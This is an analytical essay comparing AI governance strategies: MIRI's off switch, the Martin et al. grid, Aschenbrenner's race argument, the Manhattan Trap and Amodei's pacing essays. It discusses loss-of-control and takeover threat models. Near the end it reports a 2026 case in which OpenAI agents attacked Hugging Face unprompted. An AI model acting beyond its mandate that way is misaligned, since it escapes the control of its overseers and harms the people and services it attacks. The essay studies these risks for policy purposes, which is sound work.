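A strategy requires judging a variable's probable value and which action that value favors, but a research agenda can list almost every variable without making either judgment. Two variables in Dafoe's agenda show how far it does this.

The first is the leader's identity. Dafoe asks how much it matters whether the leader is based in the United States or China, or whether scientists run the project. The more someone thinks it matters, the more reason they have to help a preferred country win and to fear coming second. Dafoe doesn't favor either answer, and people who want opposite policies could both cite his question.

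He is more definite about the tradeoff between safety and performance. If safety reduces performance only slightly, and slightly better performance brings little extra profit or power, he expects the world to manage without radical new institutions. If the tradeoff is steep or the rewards for being ahead are large, he expects governance to be much harder and says it may need "more extreme solutions". He doesn't say what those solutions are or how steep he thinks the tradeoff is, but its steepness affects the kind of action he would support.

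These are the marks for eight variables in the agenda:

| Variable | Mark | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | varied | Leaders should arguably guard their capabilities if close races are more dangerous |
| Alignment difficulty | varied | A steeper cost may require more extreme solutions |
| Takeoff speed | varied | Research on the order of abilities loses value if they all arrive together |
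| Timelines | varied | Domestic politics is a less relevant topic if general AI is under 10 years away |
| Offense–defense balance | varied | Defensive technology makes a world of several powers more stable |
| Verification capacity | varied | Easier checking makes cooperation more likely |
| Public opinion | varied | An alarmed public can push a reluctant government into a race |
| Leader's country and government | mentioned | Nothing: he asks how much they matter |

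Dafoe does more than list questions, but only two of the conditions he varies, lead and alignment difficulty, affect what he thinks developers or governments should do. Takeoff speed and timelines affect what he thinks researchers should study, and the other three affect only the outcomes he expects.

One could reply that an agenda is supposed to list questions. Dafoe tells readers not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritize. He left it out because he wanted people with different skills to work on different problems. That seems a fair defense, especially for a field that had hardly begun. But although he tells researchers to look for important, tractable and neglected questions, his simplest rule is to start with whatever interests them most. A variable that few people find interesting could therefore stay on the list for years without anyone estimating its value.

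Dafoe's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), gave policy its own heading, for turning long-term goals into near-term actions. The slides also include a case where a better estimate might not have settled what to do. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. They disagreed about how to treat a small chance of enormous consequences, and people who agree about the odds of an AI catastrophe can disagree in the same way.

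### Warning signs, perceptions and existing rules

Maas's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, gives separate places to several conditions that Dafoe touched on only in passing.

One variable that governance research agendas added is whether any warning will come before a dangerous breakthrough. Some plans depend on such a warning. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) introduces 15 outlooks, including "network-building", which means developing a talented, influential community that can advise the main decision-makers at a future "crunch time". If the crucial period passes before anyone recognizes it, the community will never get to give that advice.

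Another variable is what policymakers believe about AI. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* includes research on how accidents or politicized skepticism about AI risk might change their views. It also collects cases in which a country may have started a race because it wrongly believed that a rival was pursuing a technology, including the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up of 1957 to 1962, which responded to a supposed "missile gap". A government can therefore race because it thinks its rival is ahead, and better information might do more than a treaty to stop it.

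Existing rules matter because new ones have to fit around them. Maas lists competition law, technical standards and treaties that governments might extend to AI, along with AI-specific measures such as the OECD's 2019 principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the EU's AI Act. All three came after Dafoe's agenda, so he could not have included them. Maas also asks whether states have the capacity to enforce the AI laws they pass.

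He also examines the distribution of assets in more detail, including chip factories, software and the points in the supply chain where one actor could cut off the others. His historical cases suggest that an actor can possess an asset without being able to use it. China obtained blueprints of American stealth aircraft, recruited former engineers and had access to the wreck of an F-117, but had only limited success re-engineering the fighters. If powerful AI depended on skills equally hard to copy, theft would reduce the leader's advantage less than one might expect. But an AI model may be easier to copy than an aircraft, because anyone with the weights can run it.

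Despite this long catalog, Maas used only two variables, timelines and the chance that alignment succeeds, to explain when he would change his own approach. In the comments on *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, he said he had a weakly held preference for combining several outlooks, chiefly those that produce information or keep options open. If timelines were extremely short and alignment had a reasonably good chance of success, he would switch to writing policies tailored to future AI and preparing to align the first general system, which could then reduce the danger from unsafe ones. If alignment were extremely unlikely to succeed, he would try to delay such AI or prevent anyone from building it.

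One commenter objected that people don't need to choose an outlook, since they should pursue all of the many ways to improve the future. Maas agreed that many can be combined but noted that some conflict. For example, supporting one developer in a race makes it harder to organize a joint project. Talking openly with policymakers about artificial general intelligence helps people who want laws written for it, but hinders those who would rather set precedents through rules for today's systems.

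Another commenter criticized a table in which Maas arranged the outlooks by optimism about technology and optimism about governance. Readers could infer from it that a person's position on those two scales determines the right strategy, when many strategies fit the same position. The commenter thought that identifying a single best strategy would take far more dimensions. Maas accepted that the format had drawbacks.

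### MIRI's case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) added a recommendation to its research agenda. Barnett and Scher wrote the paper for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence. They believe the current course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. People could lose control of powerful AI, malicious actors could misuse it, great powers could go to war, or an authoritarian regime could make its rule permanent.

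Where Dafoe organized questions by field of study, Barnett and Scher organize them around four ways the world might respond:

- **Light-Touch:** governments regulate AI development only lightly.
- **US National Project:** the American government makes advanced AI a national project.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build a shared ability to restrict dangerous AI and eventually stop work at the frontier.

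The scenarios differ in how far governments take charge and whether they act alone, against one another or together, and they depend on different variables. Light regulation could be safe if alignment were easy enough for competing companies to get right and society could defend itself against misuse. A national project would need a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, rivals who neither stole its results nor went to war to stop it, and leaders who didn't use their new power to entrench themselves. Sabotage can restrain a project only if other states can find and damage it. An off switch requires rival powers to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them.

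MIRI distinguishes the Off Switch from the Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for restricting dangerous AI internationally, and the Halt is a coordinated stop to frontier AI activities at some later point. A government could support building the Off Switch without having decided on a Halt. If alignment proved easy, there would be much less reason for a Halt, but governments might still want the Off Switch to protect against misuse or a destabilizing race.

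MIRI's *Summary* favors this path because the team found unacceptably high levels of catastrophic harm on every other one. The argument also has to show that this path is feasible, and Dafoe's conditions for cooperation make that harder. He thought AI did poorly on four of the six, including ease of verification and the incentive to cheat, and an off switch depends on both. Its supporters can answer that building the infrastructure would improve those conditions, since countries that can monitor one another's AI work have less to fear from an agreement. That answer is strongest if countries start building before AI becomes too valuable to give up.

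An off switch might also increase one of the four risks. An authority able to stop any AI project would be very powerful, and an authoritarian government that captured it could use it to suppress rivals while continuing its own work. Designers would have to divide control over the switch without making it too slow to use.

By the test for "assumed", Barnett and Scher assume a high likelihood of catastrophe on the current course. Readers who put it much lower could accept their list of questions and reject their recommendation. Recommendations also depend on which risks are considered. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focuses on takeover by misaligned AI, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Barnett and Scher's list also includes misuse by malicious rogue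 actors, which counts against plans that would put powerful systems in many hands. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power might favor those plans because they spread access to such systems.

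## Which conditions do comparisons of rival strategies vary?

MIRI compared four scenarios and recommended one. In December 2024 Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke published a comparison that recommends different strategies under different conditions. Their *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* covers three plans that, in their view, underlie most advocacy and research on AI governance:

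- **Cooperative Development:** governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead of careless ones and use their lead to build protective technologies and spread them widely. No project tries to dominate the others.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a small group of allies takes effective control of its AI companies and tries to build aligned AI first. Aschenbrenner's is one of the plans they place here.
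- **Global Moratorium:** countries jointly slow or stop AI development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling chips, until they can safely continue.

### The grid

Martin and colleagues place the strategies on a grid of alignment difficulty against timelines. They call timelines under 5 years short, those from 5 to 20 years medium, and those beyond that long. Difficulty runs from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers also need experimental methods, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, either they need fundamentally new approaches or nothing works.

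The original is a finely shaded heat map, but the accompanying text supports this simplified version:

| Alignment | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
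| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least below 10 years | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is easy and the timeline is 25 years, regulators have time to learn what works, and many organizations can use AI systems for defense because most of those systems are trustworthy. A race would bring dangerous AI and international conflict closer without securing a lasting advantage any sooner. Cooperative Development also avoids giving one project so much power that its failure or corruption would be disastrous.

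If the timeline is four years, the preferred strategy becomes Strategic Advantage. Developers can still make AI safe, but laws, treaties and new defenses may not be ready before dangerous abilities spread. A government project could restrict access to them and respond quickly to misuse. Racing also has a smaller downside than in the 25-year case, because AI would arrive soon anyway.

If the timeline stays at four years but alignment difficulty rises to 9, it no longer matters who wins, because nobody could control the result. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race", and they favor a moratorium because it is the only one of the three plans that would stop the race.

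Even when alignment is as hard as level 9, the recommendation with 25 years left still leans toward Cooperative Development rather than a moratorium. Researchers might find a safer kind of AI in that time, and campaigners who pushed for a halt too early could use up their political influence.

The advice for extremely short timelines is harder to defend. If AI could arrive by 2027, the paper finds a stronger case for a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society would have so little time to prepare for misuse. It excludes Cooperative Development on these timelines because the incentives to race or defect would be too strong. But the same incentives would threaten a moratorium, which the paper describes as the hardest of the three strategies to implement. The difficulty of cooperation seems to count against Cooperative Development in the grid but not against a moratorium.

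### Can two variables stand in for four?

Martin and colleagues also discuss takeoff speed and offense–defense balance but leave them off the grid. Omitting variables keeps the number of scenarios manageable. If each has three values, two variables produce 9 combinations and four produce 81. According to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on testing strategies against several possible futures, planners can reason through a few scenarios directly but need more complicated methods for many.

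The stated reason is that takeoff speed correlates with timelines, and offense–defense balance with alignment difficulty. A later arrival does imply slower progress on average. If today's AI is at 0 and AI that can fully replace a remote worker is at 100, getting there in 20 years means averaging 5 points a year. But takeoff could still be fast, with AI gaining 1 point a year for 19 years and the other 81 in the last year.

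On one of their two definitions, takeoff runs from AI that can't significantly automate the economy to full automation, so a short timeline limits how long takeoff can last. If AI is at the start of that process today and will complete it in four years, takeoff can't last longer than four years. But a long timeline doesn't set a minimum length. On the other definition, takeoff runs from human level to far beyond it and starts roughly when the timeline ends, so neither length restricts the other.

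A moratorium that let faster chips accumulate could make AI arrive late and then improve suddenly. One plan cited in the analysis would halt frontier research for 20 years. If chip performance doubled every two and a half years during the halt, each chip would be 256 times as powerful when research resumed. The grid recommends Cooperative Development for long timelines, but Martin and colleagues think that strategy works best in a gradual takeoff and is more dangerous in a fast one.

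The paper connects offense–defense balance with alignment difficulty because harder alignment makes defensive AI less reliable and unaligned AI more of a threat. This correlation can also fail. An AI system that always does what its user wants will help a terrorist create a new pathogen, so easy alignment makes AI more useful to attackers as well as defenders. The paper accepts that advanced AI would probably produce some technologies that favor attack even if alignment were easy.

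If alignment is easy and timelines are long, the grid favors Cooperative Development, but the authors warn that this strategy may not keep the world stable if attack is much easier than defense. They think Strategic Advantage suits a temporary imbalance that gives the first mover an edge, and a moratorium suits one that is likely to persist or get worse. The choice therefore depends on how long attack stays easier, which neither axis of the grid measures.

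### What the comparison holds fixed

The grid treats all three strategies as feasible in principle. It also assumes the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Martin and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it lets them isolate the effects of alignment difficulty and timelines. Someone who expects Strategic Advantage to cause a world war may reject it even where the grid favors it, but should object to it less strongly there than elsewhere.

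Besides possible good-faith engagement with China, the grid relies on three assumptions about how people would behave:

- Governments could coordinate to slow AI down, especially after strong evidence of danger.
- Regulators could require effective safety testing.
- Malicious actors would not always overtake government-backed projects to build aligned AI.

Cooperative Development stays on the grid largely because of the assumption that China would negotiate in good faith. If it didn't, according to the paper, attempting the strategy would probably erode the West's lead and help authoritarian or reckless developers. Supporters of Strategic Advantage often believe China can't be trusted to cooperate, so the grid won't persuade them even if they accept everything it implies about timelines and alignment.

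Martin and colleagues rank the strategies by how easily campaigners could get governments to adopt them, with Cooperative Development first and a moratorium last. They leave this ranking out of the grid, but it matters to anyone who isn't sure which cell describes the world. A commenter objected that a moratorium could be the best choice even if alignment is probably easy, because misaligned AI would do so much more harm than a delay.

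The objection can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose timelines are short, with an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy and a 20 percent chance that it is very hard. Racing does no harm if alignment is easy and 100 units of harm if it is hard, so its expected harm is 20. A successful moratorium does 10 units of harm because it delays useful technology, and a failed one does 40 because careful developers lose their lead to reckless ones. The moratorium is then better than racing only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Strategic Advantage is the recommended strategy in the most likely cell, where timelines are short and alignment is easy, but the better choice depends on how feasible a moratorium is, which the grid holds fixed.

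In their reply, the authors accepted that a calculation with full probabilities would probably favor a moratorium more than the grid does. They also argued that if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium is "the worst of all worlds".

### Where the lead comes in

The grid recommends Strategic Advantage to any government facing easy alignment and a four-year timeline, whether it is two years or two weeks ahead of its nearest rival. In the same exchange with the commenter, the authors added that this strategy makes sense only for a government that expects to win the race. A government with a two-week lead has little reason to expect that.

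Martin and colleagues give lead a larger role. If AI technology spreads slowly compared with the speed of takeoff, large gaps may open between the leading projects, which increases the pressure to race and the need for international agreements. If the technology spreads easily, followers can catch up, and ordinary deterrence may prevent conflict without such strong agreements. Lead therefore counts as "varied", although they never estimate how large the American lead is or how large it would have to be for Strategic Advantage to work.

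Which lead matters also depends on the strategy. Strategic Advantage requires one country or alliance to be ahead of its rivals. Cooperative Development requires responsible developers to be ahead of irresponsible ones, who may be in the same country.

The paper also varies verification capacity, since a moratorium becomes more attractive to states if they can check that others are complying. It varies the trustworthiness of the people who would run a national project too, and gives more reason for a moratorium where trustworthiness is low. None of these variables appears on the grid, which is the part a hurried reader is most likely to use.

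A large lead can still be hard to use. Convergence Analysis, a research group whose earlier list of "theories of victory" closely matches the three strategies, describes an early debate about what the United States should do with its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell suggested that the country could use its temporary lead to make others disarm or join a close military alliance. Albert Einstein rejected a preventive war, partly because even victory would require a costly ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins.

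In two other comparisons, a central question is whether rivals can catch up. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Feldman vary how powerful AI becomes, how hard it is to catch up and whether China races. They point out that the United States can affect how hard it is to catch up by tightening or loosening export controls. *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, examines futures in which the ability to build frontier AI either stays concentrated or spreads.

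### Changing strategy later

Few frameworks consider how easily a government could replace one strategy with another. Martin and colleagues give this account:

| Starting from | To Cooperative Development | To Strategic Advantage | To a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | – | Possible if needed | Fairly straightforward |
| Strategic Advantage | Very hard | – | Very hard |
| Moratorium | Perhaps feasible | Seems infeasible | – |

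Regulators who already oversee AI companies can tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium. A government that has been racing has a harder task, because it has damaged the trust that an agreement requires and its rivals may not believe it has stopped. Countries could later switch from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but the chips built during the moratorium would make that riskier.

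How easily a government can switch strategies is also a strategic variable. Leaving a race is harder than entering it, so a government that doesn't know how hard alignment is can't count on racing now and stopping when the danger becomes clear. The paper therefore suggests that governments in doubt start with Cooperative Development, if circumstances allow.

That suggestion may underestimate the harm of waiting. The authors themselves say that cooperating with a rival that acts in bad faith can use up the lead that Strategic Advantage requires. A government might therefore keep the legal power to switch but lose any chance of winning. A failed attempt at a moratorium has a similar drawback, because it may slow the most careful developers while others continue.

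A government also has to know when to switch strategies. Martin and colleagues suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as AI that can fully replace human scientists, or the first human death caused by an unaligned AI's deliberate actions. They list the likelihood of such warnings among their wider uncertainties.

Convergence Analysis recommends a conditional plan, with a different goal and strategy for each scenario. When no plan is clearly best, it prefers actions that support several plans, such as raising public awareness of AI risk. A conditional plan is useful only if the people using it can still change course after learning which scenario has occurred.

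### Nine visions and what divides them

Delaney and colleagues compare nine strategic visions, which differ in how involved governments are, how centralized AI development is and how the major powers relate to one another. These are mostly features of the visions themselves. The uncertainties that decide between visions are listed separately as "cruxes" and include how fast AI progresses and how much it will transform geopolitics.

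The three-strategy grid omits AI's effect on geopolitics, which could change the advice. Suppose alignment is easy and AI arrives in four years, but it changes the balance of power no more than a new generation of fighter aircraft would. A country could survive coming second, so it would have much less reason to accept the risks of a race. If AI would instead let the winner disarm everyone else, countries would have a strong reason to race, and those behind would also have a strong reason to stop the leader by force.

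Delaney and colleagues also rate each vision's feasibility, though they call these ratings subjective. They then ask which policies would be desirable under each vision. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, so a policymaker can support it without resolving the cruxes. Extending the American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Here they treat the lead as something a government might try to change, and whether it should depends on the vision it has chosen.

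### Could a survey choose the variables?

Martin and colleagues drew their three strategies from the literature and discussions with experts, but describe no formal procedure for choosing the two axes. Surveying many experts could make such choices depend less on the judgment of a few authors, but existing surveys mostly cover other topics.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how severe various harms from AI would be over five years under two scenarios. In one, governments and organizations continue their existing practices, and in the other, they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers specified both scenarios, which differ in the amount of effort, so the answers can show how much the experts expect that effort to help, but not whether it would help more in a slow takeoff or with a more cooperative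 China. The panel may also be unrepresentative, since 163 of the 826 people invited through two of the recruitment channels completed the survey.

Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes closer to identifying variables because it examines the sources of disagreement about AI risk. It found that the participants least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what experts have read, so a question that divides them sharply may not be a good axis for comparing strategies.

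Researchers could choose axes by surveying experts on which strategy they recommend and what change in the world would make them recommend a different one. The conditions named most often would be good candidates for axes. The survey could still miss an assumption that nearly all the experts shared but never stated, like the one Dewar and his colleagues found in the 1987 military doctrine.

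## What do national-security race essays vary, and what do they take as given?

Martin and colleagues recommend racing only under certain conditions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends it as the best course available. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argues that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does, and by a comfortable margin. The strategic case in his chapter on competition with China comes down to five premises:

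1. AI systems will take over AI research and may reach superintelligence within months of doing so.
2. Whoever has superintelligence will be able to defeat any military that lacks it, even a nuclear-armed one.
3. The United States is ahead, but China can catch up by outbuilding it and stealing its secrets.
4. A country far enough ahead can afford to slow down for safety, and a country in a close race can't.
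5. No arms-control treaty would hold while the race is close.

He concludes that the United States must secure its AI laboratories, build its computing clusters at home, win clearly and then offer China a deal.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He then imagines superintelligence compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. If military technology advanced by ten years' worth each year, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's.

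He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable the weapons, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. His argument depends on this claim because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons isn't at the winner's mercy.

Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas applies here too. At ten times the present pace of progress, a two-year lead requires as many secret advances as a 20-year lead does now. Automated researchers might produce that many, but Aschenbrenner himself thinks American laboratories are very bad at keeping secrets.

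He varies takeoff speed in one passage but recommends racing in either case. If AI improves itself very rapidly, a lead of only months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Otherwise, the leader would need a lead of a year or more.

### How could China catch up?

Aschenbrenner rejected the view, common when he wrote, that export controls on chips had put China out of the race. China could already make chips with the 7-nanometer process used for Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's 7-nanometer chip delivered a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He also thought higher manufacturing costs would matter little. By his figures, making the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and such chips account for at most 60 percent of the cost of a data center.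 If that step cost ten times as much, the data center would cost less than 27 percent more.

He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest clusters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner thought America's advantage in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that China could easily steal it. If China stole the model weights, it wouldn't need to train a system and could use them to start automating AI research.

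Aschenbrenner differs most from Maas on how hard it is to transfer know-how. Maas's example of China's stolen stealth-aircraft designs suggests that it is hard. Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training projects, and that someone could explain the missing algorithms in a one-hour call. If he is right, the size of the American lead depends mostly on security.

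### What can the leader spend its lead on?

Aschenbrenner compares a lead of two months with one of two years. He says the leader may need to pause for six months in the middle of the transition to check that its systems are safe. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

His plan also relies on the lead to provide military superiority and persuade China that it has lost. If safety work took 18 months instead of six, only six months of a two-year lead would remain, which might not be enough for either purpose. His advice therefore assumes that alignment is easy enough for safety work to be fairly quick.

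The actual US lead seems to fall between his two cases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts China six to seven months behind, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead.

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because he thinks a country could break out of it too easily. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheater gains far more by secretly starting a crash program. But he expects the largest clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. A secret program is more plausible if somebody can steal the weights or make do with much less computing power.

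These are the marks for his chapter on China:

| Variable | Mark | How Aschenbrenner treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | varied | Two years leaves time for safety; two months doesn't |
| Takeoff speed | varied | The faster it is, the smaller a decisive lead can be |
| Security of algorithms and weights | varied | China matches the United States if laboratories stay insecure |
| Timelines | assumed | General AI may arrive around 2027, so security can't wait |
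| Offense–defense balance | assumed | In a close race, new weapons keep upsetting deterrence |
| Alignment difficulty | assumed | Extra months and computing power can make AI safe enough |
| Verification capacity | assumed | A cheater could start a crash program in secret |
| China's response | assumed | It will compete with full force, then bargain once it has clearly lost |
| Trustworthiness of an American-led project | assumed | American institutions will restrain whoever controls superintelligence |

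The last two marks need explaining. Aschenbrenner considers the possibility that China's government will be incompetent or will stifle AI with regulation, but he says he wouldn't count on it. That may be prudent, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites evidence that American companies have misrepresented China's AI goals. If China isn't yet racing for superintelligence, an American crash program could persuade it to start.

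His deal also depends on China's response. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for rules on safety and proliferation. By his own account, though, the United States would by then be on its way to complete dominance, so China would have to trust it to keep its word because nobody could force it to.

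On trustworthiness, he says superintelligence would let its owner crush dissent and that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He hopes the United States can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of its constitution. His case for an American victory would be much weaker if the winning project escaped constitutional limits.

### A coalition of democracies and a new Manhattan Project

Two other proposals from late 2024 resemble Aschenbrenner's but rely on somewhat different conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both as examples of the case for racing.

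The first came in October from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner also wants allies, but he wants the United States to lead and to trade its advantage for a settlement. A coalition that keeps its superiority indefinitely has to stay united for much longer, so whether its members continue to agree and whether each remains a democracy become strategic variables.

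The second came in November, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner bases his argument on the military value of superintelligence, whereas the commission's stated goal is AGI. According to Katzke and Futerman, a country might gain more from AGI by spreading it through its economy than by developing it first. If so, the value of the commission's program depends on how well the country uses AGI, and a country with a program designed only to acquire it could win the race without gaining much.

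The government program is itself a strategic choice. It is useful only if government control makes AGI development faster or more secure than it would be at private companies, and neither follows from AGI being important.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that they think anyone who favors racing must make, and argue that the same assumptions imply the race is too dangerous to enter. They don't estimate timelines or the probability of losing control of AI.

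The first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. According to the essays, this requires military capability to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The new capability must also defeat nuclear deterrents. The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care above all about their own survival.

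Three dangers follow, and a country has to get past each of them to win.

A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leading project before it finishes, by sabotage or by force. The leader can't escape this danger by improving its security, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the results has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman find three conditions under which a race might not risk war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be less reason to race against it. The leader might keep its project secret, but large data centers, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but that would require a close race with no time to spare for safety.

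That last condition is awkward for Aschenbrenner. A longer lead makes an accident less likely because the leader has time to be careful, but it makes an attack more likely because the rival has less hope of catching up. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out the danger of attack. An adviser who counts both dangers can't assume that a longer lead is always better.

A system able to defeat the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. It would also probably have improved very fast, leaving little time to develop new safety methods, and a race would move money and people from safety research to building the system. The two authors show convincingly that losing control would be worse, and more likely, if superintelligence were decisive than if it weren't. They also call the probability "high", which is a stronger claim, because a risk can increase tenfold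 and still be small.

Katzke and Futerman treat Aschenbrenner's assumption about American institutions as a variable. They ask whether any arrangement can make superintelligence answerable to voters. If none can, an American victory would not save democracy. A weapon that gives one country dominance over others also gives the few people who control it dominance over everyone else, so the company, project leader or officials in charge could stage a coup. A race makes a coup harder to prevent because the speed and secrecy it requires leave little room for public oversight.

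### When would rivals hold back?

If all three dangers are serious, the United States and China may both prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by betraying a partner who cooperates.

Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A country should hold back when

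> 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ 1/9.

A country that thinks there is just a 12 percent chance that its rival will hold back should therefore hold back too. This is why the two authors think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The result is sensitive to the payoff from racing when the rival does not. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 1/2. If the payoff rises to 12, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

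Another of their examples shows how estimates of risk can lead a country to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race, because 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent, it will hold back.

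### Which premise could a defender of racing reject?

If AI did not provide a decisive military advantage, much of the danger of war would disappear, along with most of the reason to race. A government could still try to keep a general technological lead over China. Katzke and Futerman consider this a separate policy and the dominant view in American politics in 2024.

A defender could instead argue that alignment is easier than they suggest. That would reduce the second danger but not the first, and it would make the third more important, because an obedient superintelligence is more useful to someone planning a coup.

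The assumption that states understand the stakes is easier to dispute. The two authors say that a rival unaware of superintelligence gives the United States no reason to race. But Aschenbrenner expects China's government to "wake up" later. A country that expects its rival to become aware in two years can reasonably start early, and may hope to finish before the rival is ready to attack. Whether it can depends on takeoff speed and how soon the rival notices.

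The most promising premise to reject, though, is that states mainly want to survive. If China's government values dominance for its own sake, it may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. The payoff for racing alone could then exceed 10, and no treaty would be stable without strong enforcement. The same argument applies to an American government that wants an "eternal 1991". A defender who rejects this premise needs evidence of what China's leaders want, because their goals can't be inferred from game theory or the military value of superintelligence.

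In a more recent model, the trust dilemma is one of several possibilities. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, researchers from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute vary the gap between two rivals, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these values, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the last case, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

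### What Amodei later treated as variable

Less than two years after proposing the democratic coalition, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

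Aschenbrenner treats takeoff speed as something a government has to prepare for, while Amodei treats it as something companies and governments can choose, much as Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested in 2014. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

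Amodei also argues that the value of delay depends on how advanced the models are. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner would use the lead during the transition to superintelligence, while Amodei wants to start using it before the models become that powerful.

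Outside evaluation also changes Aschenbrenner's assumption about verification. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which means companies can build up the capacity to verify. But evaluators inside American companies can't check Chinese companies. The New Indian Express adds that satellites can count missiles but can't show whether a data center is training a new model or answering users' questions.

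### What he says about China and the lead

Amodei still aims to stay ahead. In the September essay he says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. He wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" and to take the difficulty of verification seriously. He is blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and favors safety talks with China alongside continued export controls.

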